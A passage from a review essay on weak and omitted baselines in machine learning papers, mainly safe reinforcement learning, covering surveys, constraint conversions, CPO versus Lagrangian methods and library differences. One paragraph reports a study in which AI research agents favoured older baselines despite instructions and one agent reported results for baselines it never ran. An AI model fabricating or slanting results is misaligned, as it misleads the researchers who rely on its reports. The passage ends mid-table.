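Most of this evidence concerns weak baselines, but the same review also covers comparisons that authors leave out altogether. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that specialists know to be far slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. Only seven of the 60 reported speed relative to a standard solver, five of them in the abstract. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a win put the speed comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that authors nearly always highlight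 favourable results and rarely report unfavourable ones.

The way the samples were chosen explains part of the contrast. The group of 76 included only papers that compared speeds and claimed their method was faster, whereas the other 60 papers didn't have to compare speeds at all. Some of their authors may also have thought the slowdown was too well known to mention. Still, 53 of the 60 didn't report how much slower their method was, so a newcomer reading them would not have learned it.

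McGreivy and Hakim accept some omissions. They recommend comparing a learned solver with both standard solvers and other learned ones, and they ask authors who can't implement the other learned solvers to explain why. They also want authors to explain how they chose their baselines and to admit any doubt about which method is the best available. They want reviewers to reject badly made comparisons, but not to reject a paper because its method loses to a baseline.

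### The same complaint in other fields

Armstrong and colleagues (2009), whose work Lin describes, had given search engine researchers a similar warning 15 years earlier. They surveyed papers from 1998 to 2008 that tested ranking methods on shared collections of documents. If the reported improvements were real and built on one another, the best scores should have risen over the decade. They found "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved" in that time, and put much of the blame on weak baselines. Their method has an advantage over other surveys because it checks whether hundreds of small gains added up to higher scores, so nobody has to judge whether a particular baseline was weak.

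They also tested the common defence that a technique that improves a weak system would improve a strong one too, and found that it often didn't. Lin cites later work in which some techniques that helped a weak system made a strong one worse.

Lin reran older methods to compare them with the new ones in two neural ranking papers from 2018. He used average precision, which measures how well a system ranks relevant documents on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first paper, the new method scored 0.2971 and an older one 0.2865. Lin built the older method on a different ranking formula, tuned it thoroughly and got 0.2973, which removed the new method's advantage. The new method stayed slightly ahead on a second measure. The authors had done nothing obviously wrong, and Lin praises their tuning of a simpler baseline.

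The second paper is closer to the omissions at issue here. It compared its neural methods, which reached 0.272, only with two simple baselines and other neural methods. The omitted older method scored between 0.2956 and 0.2991 in Lin's experiments. Lin grants that the paper set out to improve on existing neural models, that it succeeded, and that its main experiments used other data. The paper could truthfully have called the older method out of scope, but readers would still not have learned that it scored higher than anything in the table. Lin offers these two papers as examples and does not claim to know how common such cases are.

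By 2021 other fields had produced many complaints of this kind. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues collected 107 papers on how researchers evaluate machine learning. Inadequate baselines were one of the recurring problems. In recommender systems, a well-tuned older method outperformed all the newer ones. In research on judging how similar images are, the best methods differed only marginally once researchers gave each the same network and tuning budget.

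Two of their examples are close to AI safety. In adversarial robustness, which concerns models that must handle inputs altered to fool them, a standard training method did about as well as newer alternatives if researchers stopped the training early. In reinforcement learning (RL), plain random search with a few minor changes outperformed many deep learning algorithms on simulated robot tasks. Much of the reputation of PPO, on which many safe RL methods build, also came from details of its code. Adding those details improved performance more than switching from TRPO to PPO did, although PPO remained ahead when both algorithms had them or both lacked them.

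These examples show that the problem occurs in many places, but not how often. Liao and colleagues collected papers by researchers who were looking for faults, and researchers seldom write papers reporting that a field's baselines were fine.

In *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) estimated how often authors leave out comparisons with state-of-the-art methods and how often they explain why. They screened 679 abstracts from the 2017 NeurIPS conference and kept 121 papers that proposed a method for supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict known answers. Two of them read each paper, and the third read it too if they disagreed. They found a comparison with a state-of-the-art method in 66 papers and none in the other 55. Only three of those 55 explained why. About 70% offered a reasonable alternative, such as quoting a published score for a method whose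 code was hard to get.

If three in 55 is even roughly right, the openly explained omissions that defenders have in mind were rare at a leading conference. The figure is uncertain because the three readers agreed well on most of their questions but poorly on those about baselines. On whether a paper explained its omission, one pair agreed scarcely more often than chance. Some readers also gave credit for a widely accepted baseline that the authors hadn't labelled as state of the art, while others did not. Király and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the result reflects missing baselines and how much reflects their own disagreement about what counts as one.

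### Recent evidence from security and from AI agents

*SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) covers work closer to safe RL. It reviews 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning with neural networks to tasks such as defending a computer network or finding flaws in websites. All had appeared at leading venues or drawn many citations. Two reviewers independently assessed each paper, and their agreement was substantial.

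McFadden and colleagues checked whether researchers had justified using reinforcement learning instead of security engineers' existing methods. In 37 papers, researchers did so by both argument and experiment, in 17 they gave only a theoretical argument, and in eight they gave neither. Thus 25 of the 66 papers lacked an adequate experimental comparison. McFadden and colleagues don't treat all of these as failures, because a comparison can be infeasible when researchers recast the task. One group, for instance, turned the defence of a company's user directory into a game between an attacker and a defender, while earlier methods only detected attacks in a fixed setting. In such cases, McFadden and colleagues ask for a theoretical argument that recasting the task was necessary, not just a statement that older methods don't apply.

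They also asked whether a reported gain came from what the agent had learned or from the information and actions that its designers had given it. Fifteen papers did not clearly show that learning had helped, and another 18 showed it only in part. The simplest test is to let an agent choose its actions at random. When McFadden and colleagues tried this on a task in which an agent disguises malicious software, the random agent already did well, so a paper without that comparison would have overstated the learning algorithm's contribution. Six of the 15 papers acknowledged the problem but did nothing to separate the two sources of improvement, so their readers are warned but cannot tell how much of the gain came from learning.

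Papers written by AI systems show some of the same habits. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents produce 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. They told the agents to include at least one strong or recent baseline, tune every method equally and never pick weak competitors on purpose. All three agents still tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when they had mentioned newer ones in their own literature surveys. Zhang and colleagues report this as an observation, without a count.

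In 24% of the papers, the experiments also departed from the agent's plan or its manuscript, for example because the code did not include a planned baseline. One agent, Kimi Code, sometimes reported results for baselines it had never run, which is fabrication and much worse than omitting them.

AI agents don't have careers, so the pressure to publish can't be the direct cause here. The agents may have picked up the habit from the human papers they learned from, or chosen older methods because these are easier to run. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either explanation. The models behind these three agents are no longer the latest, but the finding matters for safety because AI agents have begun to do alignment research, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

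### How far the figures apply to safety papers

None of these surveys took its sample from AI safety papers. McGreivy and Hakim covered fluid equations, Armstrong and colleagues covered search engines, and Király and colleagues explicitly excluded reinforcement learning. McFadden and colleagues studied algorithms that safe RL also uses, but for security tasks and without a cost limit. Liao and colleagues included work on adversarial robustness among many other subjects. Nine of the 117 papers by AI agents dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Safety researchers also work on this, but Zhang and colleagues give no separate figure for baselines in those nine papers.

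Defenders can therefore reply that other fields may differ from AI safety, and they have a good argument in the case of fluid equations. The strongest competitors there came from numerical analysis, which many machine learning researchers don't know well, and McGreivy and Hakim name this lack of expertise as one cause of weak baselines. In safe RL, the competitors mostly come from the same small field, and benchmarks such as Safety Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym include several of them, so an author is less likely to overlook the best one by accident. The risk is greater for papers that could have compared against a method from control engineering, and for alignment papers whose authors don't try a carefully written prompt.

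The rule about equal accuracy applies almost unchanged to safe RL, where an agent trades safety for reward as a numerical solver trades accuracy for speed. Comparing two agents' returns when one is much less safe is the same mistake as comparing two solvers' speeds when one is much less accurate. Reporting only the returns from Spoor and colleagues' comparison of PID control with the simple update would break this rule.

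The other reply is that coders judge a baseline "weak" with hindsight, after later work has shown which methods are good. This partly applies to Király and colleagues, whose readers could not agree on what the state of the art had been, but it barely applies to McGreivy and Hakim's first rule, because any author could have run the standard solver on a coarser grid at the time. Hindsight does not explain Zhang and colleagues' result either, because the agents they studied had named the newer methods in their own papers.

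Critics also have incentives that can lead them to underrate a method, whether it is new or old. A paper that exposes a field's weak baselines attracts attention, and its authors may put less effort into the methods they are criticizing. Leech and colleagues mention debunking papers that quietly tested GPT-3.5 instead of the stronger GPT-4. In alignment research, Jørgensen and Hansen made a similar complaint about *AxBench*.

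The figures from these surveys, including the 79% of papers with weak baselines, therefore shouldn't be applied to the safety literature. There is better evidence that omitting comparisons makes new methods look better than evidence of how much. In field after field, the advantage of new methods shrank or disappeared when somebody ran a stronger competitor, and safety researchers publish at the same conferences under the same pressures.

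The surveys contain less evidence about omissions that authors explain. Most recorded whether a comparison was missing or weak, but not whether the authors gave a good reason. Only Király and colleagues counted explanations, and they found three. A safety paper that names the methods it leaves out and says why is unlike most of the papers surveyed, and none of the surveys measured whether such papers overstate their results less.

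## Whether the excluded safe reinforcement learning methods could have been run

In safe RL, outsiders can often check whether an excluded method was inapplicable or infeasible, because researchers define safety with a formula, from which outsiders can work out what each method needs, and have published code for many methods. The claim most worth checking is that a method doesn't apply because its inventors designed it for a different safety constraint. This is sometimes true, but often researchers could run the method after a small change to the cost signal.

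### Types of constraint and how to convert them

Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sort common safety constraints into seven types and work out which ones convert into others.

| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | An episode's total cost is at most d on average |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | The number of steps in unsafe states is at most d on average |
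| Chance constraint | The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most d |
| Expected cost per step | The cost at each step is at most that step's limit on average |
| Almost-sure total cost | An episode's total cost is at most d with probability one |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | The cost at every step is at most d with probability one |
| Almost-sure cost per step, changing limit | The cost at every step is at most that step's limit with probability one |

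CPO and the usual Lagrangian methods constrain expected total cost, so an agent can meet the limit on average and still have very bad episodes. For example, an agent that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth averages 25, which satisfies the limit in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments. The same agent would break an almost-sure limit of 25 in one episode out of ten.

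Provable safety throughout training is a separate requirement, because it concerns when the constraint must hold. Wachi and colleagues list 18 methods that limit expected total cost and learn by acting in their environment, and only one of them, DOPE, guarantees safety during training. They also list eight methods for keeping the cost of each step within a fixed limit with probability one, and seven of those guarantee safety during training.

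Some conversions are easy. To turn a limit on visits to unsafe states into a limit on total cost, researchers charge a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. To turn a limit on total cost into a limit on each step, they keep track of the remaining budget b:

b(t+1) = (b(t) − c(t)) / γ, with b(0) = d

Here c(t) is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that has accumulated a cost of 24 against a limit of 25 may add at most 1 on the next step. Costs are never negative, so the total never falls, and the agent stays within the limit exactly when no step's cost exceeds the amount remaining. This works for averages and for almost-sure limits, but the limit on each step now depends on what the agent has already done, so a method designed for fixed limits needs some modification.

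A chance constraint converts only approximately, through the inequality

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

An engineer who wants failures in at most 5% of episodes can run an expected-cost method with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, no discounting and a limit of 0.05. A policy that keeps to that limit will meet the requirement, but it may be too cautious. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe state in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps meets the 5% requirement, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, which is ten times the limit.

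Wachi and colleagues give no conversion between limits on averages and almost-sure limits. Using the same limit for both doesn't work, as the agent with the occasional cost of 250 shows. But a conversion does exist if the limit on the average is zero.

### Setting the limit to zero

Let C be the total cost of an episode, the sum of γᵗ·c(t) over all steps, where no cost is negative and γ is above zero. Suppose a policy satisfies E[C] ≤ 0. Since C is never negative, its average can't be negative either, so E[C] = 0. Markov's inequality then gives, for any positive number ε,

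P(C ≥ ε) ≤ E[C] / ε = 0

This holds however small ε is, so C is zero with probability one. Since C is a sum of terms that are never negative, every term must then be zero, so the agent incurs no cost at any step, with probability one. Conversely, a policy that never incurs a cost has an average cost of zero. The two constraints therefore allow exactly the same policies.

The argument also covers almost-sure limits above zero, once researchers redefine the cost. For a speed limit, the new cost is 1 whenever the car exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. For a budget on total cost, the new cost is 1 when the running total passes the budget, and the agent receives the running total as an input so that it can act on it. Expected-cost methods such as CPO can then address the stricter problem, at least formally. The argument requires nonnegative costs, since otherwise a cost of −10 in one episode could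 cancel a cost of 10 in another.

An expected-cost method may still perform poorly at a limit of zero. With d = 0, J_C(π) − d is never negative, so the simple Lagrangian update can raise the multiplier λ but never lower it, and the agent may become too cautious to do its task. Something similar may have happened in HASARD's tests of hard constraints.

Many algorithms also learn policies that give every action some chance of being chosen. If any available action causes harm, such a policy can't have an expected cost of exactly zero. Tests can't confirm a cost of zero either, because an agent that fails in 1% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test episodes without a failure.

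The limit applies to the agent's final policy. An agent that learns about costs by incurring them will break a limit of zero while it learns, and under CPO's theorem, each update can still exceed the limit by some amount. An author may therefore have good reason to expect a poor result, but that doesn't mean the method can't be run.

### Two papers that ran methods built for other problems

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for the almost-sure limit on total cost. The method gives the agent its remaining budget as an extra input and replaces the normal reward with a heavy penalty once the budget has run out. With an infinite penalty, the best policy would stay within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. In practice the penalty is finite, so the method only approximates this.

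Sootla and colleagues ran several methods for average limits, including PID-Lagrangian, which adjusts λ by PID control. They could have called these methods inapplicable, since they describe their own problem as "a completely different problem formulation". In one task, Car Goal, a simulated car has to reach a goal near an unsafe region. The table gives results recorded during training. The 90% quantile is the cost that 90% of episodes did not exceed, and CVaR-Lagrangian limits the average cost of the worst episodes.

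| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| Sauté RL | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |
| Simple Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53.00 | 73.00 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 39.00 |

Sauté RL earned about 3% less reward than PID-Lagrangian and avoided nearly all the cost. If its mean cost is 0.22 and 99% of episodes had zero cost, the rest must have averaged at least 22.

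The comparison is a weaker test of PID-Lagrangian than it seems, because Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which was about 20 on this task. An agent that ignores safety therefore already satisfies the average version of the constraint, and PID-Lagrangian had almost nothing to correct. Its mean cost of 13.72 was well within the limit. Sootla and colleagues report "significant tuning efforts" for PID-Lagrangian, but tuning can't help much when the limit is so loose. A more useful test would give PID-Lagrangian a limit close to zero and compare the returns once both methods are about equally safe.

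They also tuned the methods unevenly. On Car Goal and a similar task, they tuned Sauté RL but left CPO and the simple Lagrangian method at their default settings. On two other tasks, they tuned the simple Lagrangian method and left Sauté RL at its defaults.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, had to change one of the competing methods itself. Their method estimates how quickly an agent's chance of still being safe shrinks over time. After many steps t from a starting state x, that chance is roughly

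c · φ(x) · gᵗ

where c is a constant, φ(x) is higher for safer starting states, and g lies between 0 and 1. With g = 0.99, for example, the chance falls by 1% at each step. The method trains the agent to earn reward while pushing g towards 1. Jang and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, including one in which a four-legged robot has to run without dropping a ball from a plate on its back.

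They compared it with unconstrained SAC, with RESPO, which predicts future violations, and with EFPPO, which minimises a cost while keeping the agent safe. EFPPO requires a cost that is never negative, so they scaled and shifted the reward to create one. They describe their changes to the baselines as minimal, and they gave all the baselines the same hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

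Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, but it may if episodes can end early. Suppose the cost at each step is 1 minus the reward. An agent that earns 0.5 per step for 200 steps has a total cost of 100, while one that earns nothing and stops after 50 steps looks better, with a total cost of 50. The safety constraint stops an agent from cutting an episode short by failing, but not from ending it in some other way. Readers can't judge whether EFPPO had a fair chance without knowing how the converted cost treated such endings.

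The shared hyperparameters are harder to defend, because methods that learn in different ways need different settings. Gronauer found that even a single algorithm needed different settings on different tasks. Sharing hyperparameters does stop researchers from picking a bad setting for one particular rival, but a fair comparison requires them to try the same number of settings for each method, including their own, and report the best for each.

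Jang and colleagues call their results "comparable" to those of modern baselines in their introduction, but later write that their method achieves a better balance of safety and performance. The evidence supports the first claim more strongly, because the baselines might have performed better with settings chosen for them.

EigenSafe also leaves out a comparison with Lagrangian SAC, a simple method that would have needed less adaptation than EFPPO. EigenSafe builds on SAC, and a Lagrangian version of SAC has been publicly available for years. In these tasks, the first failure counts as permanent. If researchers assign a cost of 1 to that failure and 0 to everything after it, the expected total cost without discounting equals the probability of failing during the episode. A cost limit of 0.01 would then mean failure in at most 1% of episodes. Because both methods would use the same underlying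 learning algorithm, the comparison would also show more clearly what the new safety estimate adds.

### When a method needs a model that nobody has

Some methods can't run on some tasks. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that guarantee safety from the first step of training. These methods need a function that checks whether an action is safe in a given state. The function may reject safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one. To build it, researchers need a model that covers all the relevant behavior of the real system, including disturbances. The function must also approve at least one action in every state the agent can reach, so that the agent can always continue safely. Krasowski and colleagues write that provably safe RL "is not applicable" where no such model exists.

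One of their two tasks is to balance a pendulum. If friction is ignored, its angle θ from the upright position obeys

angular acceleration = (g/l)·sin θ + a/(m·l²)

where g is now gravity, l the length, m the mass and a the agent's action. From this equation and the limits on a, a computer can work out a set of states from which some action always keeps the pendulum safe. The other task is a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, which takes six numbers to describe.

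The calculation soon becomes too large as systems get more complicated. Krasowski and colleagues report that one well-known way of computing safe states is infeasible for systems with more than four state variables. The car in Sootla and colleagues' experiments has 56, many of them distance measurements, and an agent in HASARD sees only the pixels on a screen. Leaving provably safe methods out of those experiments is therefore reasonable. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes use a simpler model and treat everything it leaves out as a bounded disturbance, but someone must still show that the bound holds.

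Even one of the provably safe methods, action masking, had no existing version that they could find for continuous actions, such as the thrust of a motor. Action masking lets the agent choose only from approved actions. They wrote a simple version, which requires the set of approved actions to be a box centred on the full range of actions. It did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the drone. Testing this version was more informative than leaving masking out, although a better one might have scored higher.

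Krasowski and colleagues ran five configurations of standard RL algorithms ten times each. All the provably safe methods avoided violations, while the same algorithms without protection still committed some after training had converged. They left out expected-cost methods, though the tasks allowed them. A Lagrangian method, for example, needs only a cost signal, and they were already counting violations. This omission doesn't affect their result for the provably safe methods. But readers can't tell how many violations a method without a model would have avoided, which matters to an engineer deciding whether a model is worth the effort.

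### What shared code saves

A few years ago, researchers who wanted to compare several safe RL methods often had to write much of the code themselves. Ray and colleagues had released code for four algorithms in 2019, but nobody maintained it. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a library that contains dozens of algorithms and runs them through the same interface. The library also automates one of the conversions described above, so a user can replace a single component to turn an expected-cost task into the kind that Sauté RL solves.

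Wachi and colleagues list OmniSafe and another library, SafePO, as sources of code for CPO, PID-Lagrangian, Sauté RL and several others. Of the 18 methods they list for expected total cost, 14 had public code, and OmniSafe contained ten. An author who left out one of these ten after 2023 could hardly say that there was no code to run. That claim is more plausible for the eight methods with a fixed limit at each step that must hold almost surely. Neither library contained any of these eight, although the inventors of six had published their own code. Wachi and colleagues found no public code for DOPE, the one expected-cost method with a guarantee during training.

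Even with a library, researchers need computing time, about a week for one more method on HASARD, and they still have to tune the method. To tune Sauté RL, Sootla and colleagues considered three values for each of three hyperparameters and four for another, which makes 108 combinations. Trying all of them with five runs each would take 540 runs for one method on one task. Few researchers would do this for every competing method, but they could try a small random sample of the combinations, with the same number for each method.

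Working code also doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. Ji and colleagues compared their version of PPO with those in two general RL libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. These runs measured only reward, without a safety constraint.

| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| Simulated swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |

The same algorithm scored seven times as high in one library as in another on the swimmer task, and no library was best on both tasks. Different default settings may explain much of this variation. A researcher who downloads a baseline and runs it unchanged could therefore get a poor score for reasons that have little to do with the method.

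### A test for inapplicability

Readers can again test a claim that a method was inapplicable by comparing what the method needs with what the experiments contained. Because of the conversions above, they also need to ask whether the researchers could have computed a missing item, such as a cost signal, from what they had.

Shielding is still ruled out in the traffic light example, but the exclusion of CPO is more doubtful. Dey and colleagues left CPO out of the JIRL paper, whose tasks had no cost signal. But the regret they measured is never negative and adds up over an episode, so it could serve as the cost. If they could calculate regret during training, they could have chosen a limit on it and run CPO. CPO might well have done badly, as the related methods PPO and TRPO did on some of the tasks.

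Researchers who convert a reward to include one rival method can't easily argue that another is inapplicable because it needs a cost signal. If they leave out a method because they expect it to fail at a cost limit of zero, they should give that as the reason, so that others can test that expectation.

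## Whether the missing comparison changes the result in safe reinforcement learning

Several groups have compared CPO with Lagrangian methods, so we can check whether a ranking in safe RL survives when other researchers add what the original paper lacked. CPO won the first comparison, in 2017, but lost a larger one in 2019. Its inventors had included the Lagrangian approach that later beat it, so a missing comparison can't explain the reversal.

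### CPO's first results

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task. In one, a simulated robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost whenever it leaves a safe strip narrower than the circle. In the other, it collects apples and has to avoid bombs. The robots were a point that slides across a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and the researchers ran five of the six combinations of robot and task. They trained each algorithm five times on the tasks with the point and ten times on the others. Each task had one cost limit, between 0.1 and 10.

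"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its method, CPO, with unconstrained TRPO, TRPO with a fixed penalty, and a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier during training. The Lagrangian method used the same kind of limited policy update as CPO, and the paper reported the better of two learning rates for its multiplier. On the point-mass tasks, the paper also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero, which kept the agent within the constraint limit but could cut its return substantially.

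CPO kept the cost close to the limit on all five tasks. The Lagrangian method usually ended training close to the limit but exceeded it earlier. On the circle task with the ant, for example, it stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply. The fixed penalties did worse. On the same task, an agent trained with a penalty weight of 1 incurred very high costs, and one trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. Achiam and colleagues concluded that CPO was generally better at enforcing constraints and lost no return.

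This was a reasonable comparison for its time, but trying two learning rates is not much tuning. The researchers also tried three values of a setting used to estimate costs, then used the one they chose for every method. They explained that a bad value made "the algorithm" take unsafe steps, which suggests they ran this search with CPO. If so, the Lagrangian method was tested with a setting chosen to suit CPO. The results appear only as curves, so readers can't work out the exact gaps between methods.

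### The Safety Gym result

Ray and colleagues ran CPO alongside Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on 18 Safety Gym tasks. A point, a car or a four-legged robot called Doggo had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of difficulty. They trained each algorithm three times per task, with a cost limit of 25. The obstacles moved at the start of every episode, so an agent couldn't memorise a safe route.

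To average over such different tasks, the researchers divided each return by the return of unconstrained PPO. They measured the final violation as

excess cost = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of PPO − d)

An agent within the limit scores 0, and one as unsafe as PPO scores 1. The last column of the table gives the cost over all of training, also relative to PPO.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
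|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

On a task where PPO has a cost of 75, for instance, an excess of 0.59 means a cost of about 55, more than twice the limit. The Lagrangian agents would have a cost of about 26. Their small remaining excess may be noise, because runs below the limit don't offset runs above it in the formula.

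The Lagrangian methods clearly won under the researchers' own ranking rule, which puts keeping to the limit first. Each method had only three runs per task, but its averages rest on 54 runs, and CPO had far more excess cost on each of the three robots. CPO also earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, so a table showing only return would have suggested that CPO won.

The Lagrangian methods' win is less impressive on Doggo, where Lagrangian TRPO earned 5% of unconstrained PPO's return and Lagrangian PPO earned nothing. Both stayed within the limit largely because they didn't learn the task. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's. None of the three constrained methods would be usable for a walking robot that has to be safe.

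### Why CPO may have done worse

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure on their tasks to approximation error, and infer that these tasks were harder than the ones on which CPO had succeeded. At each update, CPO predicts how a change in the policy will change the cost. It assumes that the cost changes linearly with the policy's parameters, and estimates the slope from a sample of episodes.

Such errors could keep an agent above the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and every update leaves the cost 10 higher than CPO predicted. If the agent's cost is 35, CPO chooses an update that it predicts will lower the cost by 10, but the cost stays at 35 and CPO chooses the same step again. CPO carries no penalty over to the next update, whereas a Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising until the penalty was large enough to bring the cost down. This explanation fits the results, but Ray and colleagues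 didn't test it.

Another possible cause of the high costs is that Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor. The predictor gives the agent a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. In the original experiments it removed almost all of the remaining violations, but CPO came close to the limit without it too. Leaving it out therefore seems unlikely to explain costs so far above the limit, unless the predictor matters much more on harder tasks.

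Ray and colleagues also used fewer steps of experience per update for the point and the car (30,000, compared with 50,000 or 100,000 in the 2017 paper), which may have made their cost estimates noisier. Their neural networks were much larger, too. Neglect of CPO probably doesn't explain the result, since Achiam worked on both papers.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, produced a similar ranking. It has 72 test tasks for robots, including drones and arms, and uses TRPO as the learning algorithm for every method. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall. CPO-type methods kept more of the reward but became less safe on robots with many joints. Neither type avoided violations altogether when the cost limit was set to zero.

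The comparison by Zhao and colleagues supports the Safety Gym result, but less strongly than a fully independent test would. They built their benchmark partly on Safety Gym and on Spinning Up, a library by Achiam that Ray and colleagues had also used for PPO. Their comparison averages over families of methods, and both families include a variant that did worse than the plain method. They also tuned settings specific to some methods. The settings they name include the learning rate of the Lagrangian multiplier but none specific to CPO.

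### The same algorithms in other people's code

If a fault in one piece of code caused CPO's violations, they should disappear in another. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the group behind OmniSafe, allows this check by comparing the group's SafePO library with two older code bases, one released by Ray and colleagues and one by Gronauer. Averaging the paper's figures over four navigation tasks gives the following costs, as multiples of the limit of 25.

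| Code | CPO | TRPO, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 1.52 | 1.09 |
| Ray and colleagues' code | 2.79 | 0.92 |
| Gronauer's code | 2.46 | 0.78 |

CPO exceeded the limit on all four tasks in all three code bases. The Lagrangian method exceeded it in four of the 12 cases, by at most 29%. A fault in one group's code therefore doesn't explain CPO's violations, although CPO's average excess was more than three times as large in Ray and colleagues' code as in SafePO.

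On six tasks in which a robot has to run forward without breaking a speed limit, whether CPO or the Lagrangian method did better depended on the code. CPO exceeded the cost limit on none of the six tasks in SafePO, three in Ray and colleagues' code and one in Gronauer's, while the Lagrangian method exceeded it on two in each. Ji and colleagues also summarise all ten tasks by dividing average reward by average cost. By that measure, CPO beats the Lagrangian method in SafePO (0.56 against 0.51) but loses in the other two code bases (0.27 against 0.40, and 0.17 against 0.46). The ratio is a poor measure for safe RL because an agent can raise it by cutting its cost far below the limit, but a researcher who used it could have reported either ranking by choosing a library.

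CPO looks even better in SafePO's results on a larger set of 20 navigation tasks. The table gives averages over those tasks, with cost as a multiple of the limit and return relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Method | Tasks over the limit | Mean cost | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, simple update | 6 of 20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| PPO, PID control | 11 of 20 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| TRPO, simple update | 12 of 20 | 1.23 | 0.64 |
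| CPO | 12 of 20 | 1.32 | 0.67 |

CPO builds on TRPO, so the fairest comparison is with the Lagrangian version of TRPO. In SafePO, the two perform almost equally, while the Lagrangian version of PPO is safer but gets about half as much reward. Ray and colleagues had found a large gap between CPO and both Lagrangian methods, but in SafePO much of the gap seems to be between PPO and TRPO.

Evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning suggests that such differences between libraries are common. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five public versions of PPO on 56 Atari games with matching settings. Three beat a professional human tester in half their training runs, and the other two did so in less than 15%. Even the three better versions differed significantly from one another on nine games.

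One cause was that one library allowed longer episodes than the others. Once the researchers made the maximum length equal, the differences on three of the nine games disappeared. A mismatch like this could do more harm in safe RL, because the cost limit usually applies to a whole episode. A total cost of 25 is a stricter limit over 2,000 steps than over 1,000.

Hundal and colleagues then repeated three experiments from an earlier study of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. The earlier researchers had looked for the DDPG settings that worked best on a simulated running robot. Hundal and colleagues used a different library's version of DDPG and trained five agents per setting.

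| Setting | Earlier finding | Finding with the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the neural network | The largest network was best | The largest was level with a smaller one |
| Scaling of the reward | No scaling was best | No clear difference |
| Examples per update | 128 was best | 128 was best |

The study describes two of the three outcomes as flipped, but in both cases a clear win became a tie rather than a loss. It counted one setting as better only if the difference was statistically significant and the 95% interval for the chance that one setting beats the other extended above 75%. With five agents per setting, a modest real advantage could easily fail this test. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt small gaps between algorithms from different libraries, but it doesn't establish that changing the library often reverses a ranking.

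### When the cost limit changes

In a paper they revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues tested how much the ranking of Lagrangian methods depends on the cost limit. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four that involve steering a point around hazards and four that involve running under a speed limit.

They first trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, to map how much return an agent can get at each level of cost. From this map they chose the fixed multiplier that should just meet a given limit. They then compared it with the simple update and with PID control at two limits per task. Every configuration had ten runs, which makes

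8 tasks × (25 multipliers + 3 methods × 2 limits) × 10 runs = 2,480 runs

The whole experiment took about 57,000 CPU core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine.

The reversal between the simple update and PID control, mentioned earlier, came from the circle task with the point robot. The table adds the fixed multiplier, the costs and the standard deviations over ten runs.

| Method | Return at limit 10 | Cost at limit 10 | Return at limit 25 | Cost at limit 25 |
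|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 43.42 ± 3.35 | 3.91 ± 2.60 | 45.16 ± 1.06 | 4.75 ± 3.93 |
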